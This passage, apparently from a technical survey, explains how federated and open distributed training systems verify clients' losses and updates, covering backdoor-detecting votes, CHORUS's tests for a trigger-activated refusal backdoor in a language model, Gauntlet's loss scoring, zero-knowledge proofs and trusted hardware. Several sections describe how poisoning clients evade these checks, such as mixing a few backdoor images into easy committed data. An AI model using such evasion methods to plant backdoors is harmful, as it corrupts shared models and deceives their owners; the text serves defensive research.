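Each voter compares the new model's mistakes with those of recently accepted models, class by class. Once training has settled, an honest round should change the error rates only slightly. A backdoor often disturbs the error rates of one or two classes, so a voter rejects the model if the change is larger than expected from recent models. The model changes too quickly for this comparison in the first rounds, but Andreina and colleagues found that backdoors inserted then soon disappeared.

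On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, the system detected up to 100% of the backdoor attacks and rejected fewer than 5% of clean models. None of the voters had examples of the backdoor, so they must have detected its side effects. Detection stayed high even when the attackers first checked on their own data that the poisoned update would pass. They had never seen the other clients' data, so they could not check the update on it.

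But voters can lie, like the testers in the systems described earlier. A malicious voter can approve a poisoned model or reject a clean one, and the server can't check votes, just as it can't check reported losses.

An honest majority limits the damage malicious voters can do but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose ten clients vote and up to four may be malicious. To prevent those four from blocking every clean model, the server has to require at least five votes for a rejection. When the model is poisoned, the four vote to accept it, so at least five of the six honest voters have to notice the problem. If each notices with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the server rejects the model 66% of the time. With ten honest voters, it would reject the model 99% of the time. With five malicious voters, the server would have to require six votes, and the five honest voters could never reject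 a model by themselves.

Voting has one advantage over loss-based weighting, which is that a single false vote changes nothing unless the result is close.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes CHORUS, a system in which participants exchange updates to a language model and test directly for backdoors in the updates they receive. In the experiment, the attacker trained its model to refuse a request whenever a trigger appeared. The attacker's average score on the receivers' test was 93% in round 3, while honest senders never averaged more than about 10%.

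The test became less reliable as training went on. From round 18, a few receivers scored the attacker below the rejection threshold, and by round 24 its average had fallen to 47%. According to the paper, this happened because the attacker's model had memorised the trigger so thoroughly that the demonstrations in the test prompts hardly changed its behaviour. CHORUS therefore relies on a majority vote among receivers and adds a second test that grows stronger over time. The vote protects against an honest receiver's mistake, but it again requires most receivers to report their results truthfully.

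### Language models trained by strangers

The largest working examples of independent loss measurement come from outside ordinary federated learning. In these projects, anyone can join in training a language model over the internet and receive digital tokens for useful work. Participants train on public text instead of private data, but here too, if the organisers trusted participants' claims without checking them, they could pay for work that was never done.

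Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a system for this called Gauntlet, which runs on the Bittensor blockchain. Participants called validators test other participants' updates. A validator measures the loss on a random sample of the training text, applies one update with a reduced step size, and measures again:

$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta)$$

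Here $\theta$ is the current model, $\Delta$ the update and $\beta$ the step size. If the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.98, the score is 0.02. The score is the same as Zeno's, but without the penalty for the update's length.

The scores varied greatly from round to round, even when a participant changed nothing. The validator therefore uses them only to rank the participants it tests in the same round. It keeps a rating for each participant that rises and falls with these rankings, much as a chess rating does with wins and losses.

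All the updates are public, so a lazy participant could copy someone else's and get a good score. To prevent this, the system assigns each participant its own portion of text in every round. The validator scores each update on both the assigned text and a random sample. An update usually helps most on the text behind it, so an honest participant should normally do better on its assigned portion. For a copier, the two scores differ only by chance. The validator keeps a running average of which score was higher and multiplies the participant's rating by it, so a copier's average and final score both stay near zero.

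Checks that need less computation cover more participants. They test whether an update arrived on time, has the right format and comes from a recent enough copy of the model. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so eight failures in a row reduce it to a tenth.

### What happened in the two training runs

In the first run, which Lidin and colleagues reported in May 2025, participants trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. The validators could test five participants per round, and the model update combined the updates from the 15 highest-scoring participants with equal weight. At least ten of the 15 updates in any round were therefore included because of their senders' past scores, without a loss test of their own.

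The finished model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, the same as a model the team trained conventionally for comparison. On two other tests, the models scored within half a percentage point of each other. In the first half of training, the open run learned faster per round. Lidin and colleagues suggest that the payments encouraged participants to process more data or tune their training. The team could not measure how much data each participant used, so the comparison does not show that the method was more efficient.

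The second run was much larger. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). At least 70 different participants contributed, each with eight or more high-end graphics processors. An average of 24.4 were active in each round, and the system used updates from an average of 16.9 and at most 20. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on almost twice as much text. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on HellaSwag, with 80.6% against 84.3%.

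These runs show that measuring losses independently is practical for large models and compatible with good results. They provide much less evidence about attackers, because neither report gives the number of dishonest participants, the share of them that the validators caught, or the result of a run without the tests. The second run left out the updates of an average of 7.5 active participants per round, but those participants were not necessarily cheating. The organisers kept more participants active than they needed so that others could replace anyone who left.

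In simulations for the first run, the rating clearly distinguished an ordinary participant from one that used twice as much data and from one whose model was three rounds out of date. None of the simulated participants tried to deceive the validator.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. A participant may do harm that the loss test does not detect, which would include a backdoor. It may also send one very bad update before its score has time to fall. To limit the damage from such an update, the system in the first run scaled all updates to the same length before combining them, and the second run scaled them relative to the median length. The team says this greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious participants in the first run, but gives no figures.

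The validators also have to be honest. They put up tokens that they can lose for misconduct, and the blockchain combines several validators' scores to decide the payments. In the first run, however, only the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the list of the 15 updates to use. A dishonest validator in that position could have chosen updates regardless of their losses.

### What these systems can do that a federated server cannot

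Gauntlet works under conditions that most federated learning lacks, and a hospital network usually has none of them. The validators can draw test examples from the same public text that the participants train on, so they have representative data. They can assign text to each participant and check whether the participant's update reflects that text. They also see every update, because no one needs secure aggregation to protect public text.

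When the data is public, a validator can repeat a participant's training. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes another open-training system, in which validators follow randomly assigned participants, rerun part of their training and compare the results. This checks the computation rather than the quality of the update, so participants must train in a way that a validator can reproduce, whereas Gauntlet lets them use more data or change their settings as long as the loss falls.

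Rerunning the training would also expose a false loss, but only a server with the client's data could do it.

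## Proofs and trusted hardware for the client's computation

A server that cannot see the client's data cannot recompute a reported loss, but the client can prove that it calculated the loss correctly. A zero-knowledge proof does this with cryptography and reveals nothing about the data beyond the loss itself. Trusted hardware in the client's device gives similar assurance with much less computation, if the server trusts the hardware.

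### Proving a single loss

The proof depends on a commitment, a short code that the client computes from its data. The code does not reveal the data, and the client cannot find other data that would give the same code. A round could then work as follows:

1. The client commits to its dataset and sends the commitment to the server.
2. The server sends the current model.
3. The client runs the model on every committed example and averages the losses.
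4. It sends the average, with a proof that the committed data and this model give that number.
5. The server checks the proof, using only the commitment, the model, the reported loss and the proof itself.

In the first example of a loss, the client with three images of digits could prove that its average loss is 1.80. If it reported 0.10 instead, it would have a negligible chance of producing a proof that the server accepts.

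To make the proof, the client turns the calculation into equations between whole numbers, for example by expressing each value in millionths. Additions and multiplications are easy to express this way, but exponentials and logarithms usually require lookup tables. The proof system encodes the equations as polynomials and tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so with more than $2^{250}$ possible points, a false equation would almost certainly fail the test. The server therefore does not have to repeat the calculation.

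*ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) uses such proofs in a decentralised system, where clients record their updates on a shared ledger instead of sending them to a server. Each client commits to its newly trained model and to a private test batch, and proves the model's loss on that batch. When a client adds an update to the ledger, it links it to the four updates with the lowest proved losses in a random selection of earlier ones. These links help the earlier updates enter the shared model, so a low loss still gives a client more influence, but the client can no longer make up the loss it reports.

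This type of proof needs a one-time setup with a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could forge proofs, so the clients have to trust the committee that runs the setup. The proof also does not show that the client kept the test batch out of its training data.

### What a loss proof costs

Taherpour and Wang proved the loss of a 1.3-million-parameter image model on ten images in 76 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) and in 665 seconds on a 16-core server processor. The client needed a 31-gigabyte key to make the proof. Checking the proof took a tenth of a second.

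For a small language model, the proving time grew in proportion to the number of examples. If the same holds for the image model, proving the average loss over 500 images would take just over an hour per round on the GPU and far longer on a phone. Each client held about that many images in ARFL's CIFAR-10 tests.

Clients in ZK-HybridFL publish their updates first and have two rounds to supply the proofs, so that training does not have to wait. Taherpour and Wang consider this long enough even for the 76-second proof, but they report rounds of 24 to 30 seconds, so two rounds last at most 60 seconds. A client with one GPU would fall further behind in every round.

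A server could reduce the work by picking a few of the committed examples at random in each round and asking for a proof of the loss on those alone. The loss estimate would be less precise. If the losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over ten has a standard error of about 0.16.

Some systems are faster because they prove much less. In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), each client proves that its loss is below a limit such as 0.5, without revealing the loss. On MNIST, this took less than half a second and produced a proof of 0.8 kilobytes. But as Commey and colleagues acknowledge, the prototype's equations cover only the comparison with the limit, not the model or the loss calculation. A client with a loss of 4 could therefore enter 0.1 and produce a valid proof.

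*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest models. A company commits to the parameters of a language model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the company proves the model's loss on them. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, the commitment time was 138 seconds and the proving time was 53 seconds. At 13 billion parameters, the proving time was 131 seconds. These figures are sums of separately timed operations on artificial inputs, not timings of complete proofs. The protocol also hides the model and reveals the test data, whereas a federated server knows the model and must not see the data.

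### Proving all of local training

A proof of the loss does not cover the update, so a client could prove its true loss and then send a reversed gradient. To rule this out, the client would have to prove every step of its local training, including the gradient calculation and the change in the parameters. The protocol would also have to fix the order of the batches, for example with a random number from the server. Otherwise the client could choose an order that suited it.

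According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), researchers thought until very recently that proofs of correct training were impractical for large neural networks. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) present Kaizen, a system that makes them possible for a network with 10 million parameters. After each training step, the client proves that it carried out the step correctly and that its proof for all the earlier steps was valid. The last proof therefore covers the entire training, and its size does not depend on the number of steps.

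The preprint gives a proving time of 22 minutes per step with batches of 16 images. Liang and colleagues cite just under 15 minutes for the later published version. At the published version's speed, a client making five passes over 500 images would take 160 steps and need about 39 hours to prove one round. Proof systems built for GPUs can take under a second per step on simpler networks of a similar size.

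The table compares several systems. The figures for Kaizen and for ZKAudit, another system for proving training, are those that Liang and colleagues cite.

| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-HybridFL | Loss on 10 images | 3,600 | 0.5 s | 21 KB | 0.02 s |
| ZK-HybridFL | Loss on 10 images | 1.3 million | 76 s | 118 KB | 0.1 s |
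| zkLLMPoT | Loss on 512 tokens | 1.1 billion | 53 s | 17 MB | 0.4 s |
| ZKAudit | Training | 3.5 million | 328 s per step | 9 KB | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | Training | 10 million | 882 s per step | 1.6 MB | 0.1 s |

In FedLAW's basic form, clients return a single gradient instead of training for several passes. A client could then prove its loss and gradient together from the same committed data, using roughly as much computation as one training step on the whole dataset. The server could verify that the loss and gradient came from the same data, which it cannot do in FedLAW or ARFL.

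A client that proves only its loss still has to show which model the proof is about. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), clients first send their performance figures, a proof, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the trained model. The server requests the model only if the figures are good enough, and removes a client whose model does not match the hash.

Most existing systems check much less than this. *SoK* (2026) reviews designs in which weak devices hand their training to a stronger machine. One design runs the training on cloud services, assumes the code there is correct, and does not verify how many samples or passes the training used. "Verifiable federated learning" also often refers to checking the server. For example, in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026), the server proves that it excluded outlying updates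 and averaged the rest correctly.

### Range proofs under secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' numbers, so it cannot detect an absurd one. Suppose 99 clients have an average loss of 0.5 and the hundredth reports −49.5. The overall average is then 0, and the server cannot determine why.

A range proof shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. Suppose clients report their losses in thousandths, and the server accepts values from 0 to 4.095. The client commits to twelve binary digits, proves that each is 0 or 1, and proves that together they encode the loss it reports. A loss of 0.300 is 300 thousandths, or 000100101100 in binary. Twelve binary digits cannot encode −49,500 this way, so the client cannot prove that a loss of −49.5 is in range.

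Under this rule, the hundredth client could only move the average to between 0.495 and 0.536. But it could still report a loss of 0, whatever its real loss, because 0 is within the allowed range.

Most range proofs in federated learning apply to updates. They show that no parameter changes by more than a set amount, or that the length of the whole update is within a limit. In *RoFL* (2021), the work for both client and server grows in proportion to the number of parameters, while the size of the combined proof grows much more slowly. For the 1.3-million-parameter model in ZK-HybridFL, proving that the update's length was within the limit took 26 seconds on a CPU and 2.6 seconds on a GPU, a small fraction of the time needed to prove the loss on ten images.

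*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) combines range proofs with a form of secure aggregation that malicious clients cannot halt. Each aggregation takes three exchanges of messages, while an earlier system with the same protection needed 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients. Ma and colleagues note that malicious clients can still affect the sum by "misreporting their private inputs in a pre-defined legitimate range".

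### What trusted hardware signs

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs programs in isolation from the rest of the device. It can produce a signed report about what it has run, a process called remote attestation. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the report typically contains a hash of the program, some data about its execution, and a signature made with a key that the manufacturer endorses. The server compares this hash with the hash of the expected program, and the two differ if someone has altered the program to report a loss of 0.

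A matching hash shows which program the device loaded, but an attacker may still take control of the program while it runs. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called Sentinel. Training takes place outside the protected environment, while a recorder inside that environment logs the order in which the program's steps run and what happens to the important variables, including the data, the gradients and the loss. At the end of the round, the device signs the log together with the update and a fresh random number from the server, so the client can't reuse an old report. The server checks, for example, that the loss came from running the model, and could then use the logged loss instead of a separate message from the client.

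Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Training took about 9% to 20% longer with the recorder, and memory use rose by less than 1%. One pass over 256 CIFAR-10 images with a small image model took 18.2 seconds with the recorder and 15.2 without it. The server checked the log in 6 milliseconds. By comparison, Taherpour and Wang's proof for a broadly similar model took over ten minutes for ten images on a much more powerful processor.

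Sentinel also did well against attacks. In one test on heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, attackers redirected the training program to plant a backdoor. The backdoor worked on 38.5% of the test images under FedAvg and on none under Sentinel. All the attacks in the experiments tampered with the program or its variables during training, which is what the recorder is designed to detect. The dataset becomes read-only before training begins, so Sentinel would not detect false data that the client had loaded before then.

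The server has to trust the processor and its signing key, the recorder, and the privileged software that controls the device's memory. Anyone who extracted the key could sign a report of training that never happened. Zhang and colleagues consider attackers who break in through software, and they do not claim a full defence against people with physical access to the device. In federated learning, a client that wants to under-report its loss may well own the device and so have that access.

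Systems in use have mostly put trusted hardware on the server's side. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes a federated learning system for agriculture that uses attested virtual machines to protect users' data in the cloud, and mentions that Papaya, Meta's federated learning system, also uses trusted hardware. This lets clients check the server, but it does not help the server check a client's loss. Google's attestation of phones applies to clients, but not to the losses they report.

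### Training logs

A client could also keep a log of its training and let someone repeat parts of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this to show that someone had done the work of training a model and had not stolen it. The trainer saves the parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier starts from one saved version, repeats the recorded steps, and checks that the result is close to the next saved version. An exact match can't be required because the same training can give slightly different results on different hardware.

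The proposal relied on the argument that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. Later work found a counterexample. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that a verifier could easily stop the forgeries published until then by changing its settings, but it also presented new forgeries that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. It concluded that nobody can design a provably secure check of this kind without a better understanding of how training works.

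A forged log can also contain the wrong data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a different sequence of batches may lead to the same final model. Two logs with different data then both pass, and the verifier cannot tell which data the trainer used.

Even a secure log would be of little use to a federated server, because anyone with the data needed to repeat the steps could compute the loss directly.

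### A true loss on chosen data

Proofs, attestation and logs all leave the client free to choose its data. Suppose a client has 600 mislabelled images, on which the model's loss is 4.1, while the nine other clients have losses of 0.3. If the client committed to these images and proved its loss, ARFL with $\lambda = M$ would give it no weight. Instead, it commits to 600 clear, typical digits from a public collection. The model gives the correct label of each a probability of 0.99, so the client correctly computes a loss of 0.01, proves it, and receives a weight of 0.13. The inverse rule would give it 0.77.

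A client with only five easy images could report a low loss, but ARFL gives less weight to small datasets, and the commitment can also bind the client to a dataset size. The client could add copies of the five images, which would make the dataset larger without changing the loss. If the server demanded a proof that all the images were different, the client could change a few pixels in each copy.

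The proof does prevent some lies. If the client has to commit to its data before it sees the initial model, it cannot report a loss of 0 in the first round, because no ordinary image has a loss far below 2.3 at the start of training. That report would have given the client a weight of 0.31 under ARFL.

A client that has to prove only its loss can still do serious harm, by proving the loss on the easy images and then training on the mislabelled ones and sending the result. If it must also prove that it trained on the committed data, the easy images produce almost no update, because the model already gets them right. With a weight of 0.13, the client would then slow training by about 13% but would not push the model in a harmful direction.

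A mixture gets around this. The client could commit to 590 easy images with a loss of 0.01 and ten images for a backdoor with a loss of 5. The average is

$$\frac{590 \times 0.01 + 10 \times 5}{600} \approx 0.09$$

which is still well below the honest clients' 0.3. The client could prove both this loss and all of its training, and its update would come almost entirely from the ten harmful images.

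Taherpour and Wang recognise that a malicious client in ZK-HybridFL can select test examples on which its model does well, or invent easy ones, and then give a valid proof of the result. In their main experiments, the attackers instead added noise to their updates. With 30% attackers, accuracy on MNIST was 88%, compared with 50% for an earlier ledger system that tests updates on public data. Noise usually raises a model's loss, and attackers that do not choose their test data have to report that higher loss. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the proofs may not account for the whole gap in accuracy.

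### Partial remedies

To deal with clients that choose their own test data, Taherpour and Wang use a public set of about 400 examples. Any participant can measure a published model's loss on this set and raise a challenge if it differs from the proved loss by more than 0.01. This limit is far too strict. Suppose an honest client's ten test examples and the public set come from the same distribution, and single losses have a standard deviation of 0.5. The two averages would differ by more than 0.01 about 95% of the time by chance. With heterogeneous data, honest clients would fail even more often. Taherpour and Wang also assume in their security argument that a client loses some of its deposited tokens when it submits a misleading loss, but they state elsewhere that the system penalises only unfounded challenges.

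Clients would find it harder to invent data if the source of the data signed it. A hospital's scanner could sign every scan, and the hospital could prove that each scan in its commitment has a valid signature without revealing any of the scans. The server would have to trust the scanner and its key. The signature would not cover the diagnosis, so a dishonest hospital could still attach wrong labels, and it could also pick only the easiest genuine scans. To prevent such selection, the scanner could number its scans, and the server could require a proof that covered every number from 1 to 600. Signatures help less with ordinary photographs, because a camera would also sign a photograph of a screen.

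The server could also choose the test items itself, as the auditor does in zkLLMPoT. It should choose them only after the client has fixed its update, as in Zeno. In a federated version, the client would commit to its update, the server would pick images from its own collection, and the client would prove the updated model's loss on them. A server that sees every update can measure this loss without a proof. But under secure aggregation, the server cannot test updates individually. The proof would let it check the loss for each update while the update stayed hidden. The client would also have to prove that the tested update was the one it added to the sum. The test would still have the limits of any test on server-held data.

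Finally, the server could ask questions about the committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how ZKAudit does this. The trainer first commits to the data and the model and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later ask the trainer to compute any function of the data and model and prove that the answer is correct. A federated server might ask how many examples each class has, or whether any label is much more common than expected. To judge the answers, it would need to know what real data look like. An attacker who knew the questions could prepare data that passed, and an honest client would fail if nearly all its images were sevens.
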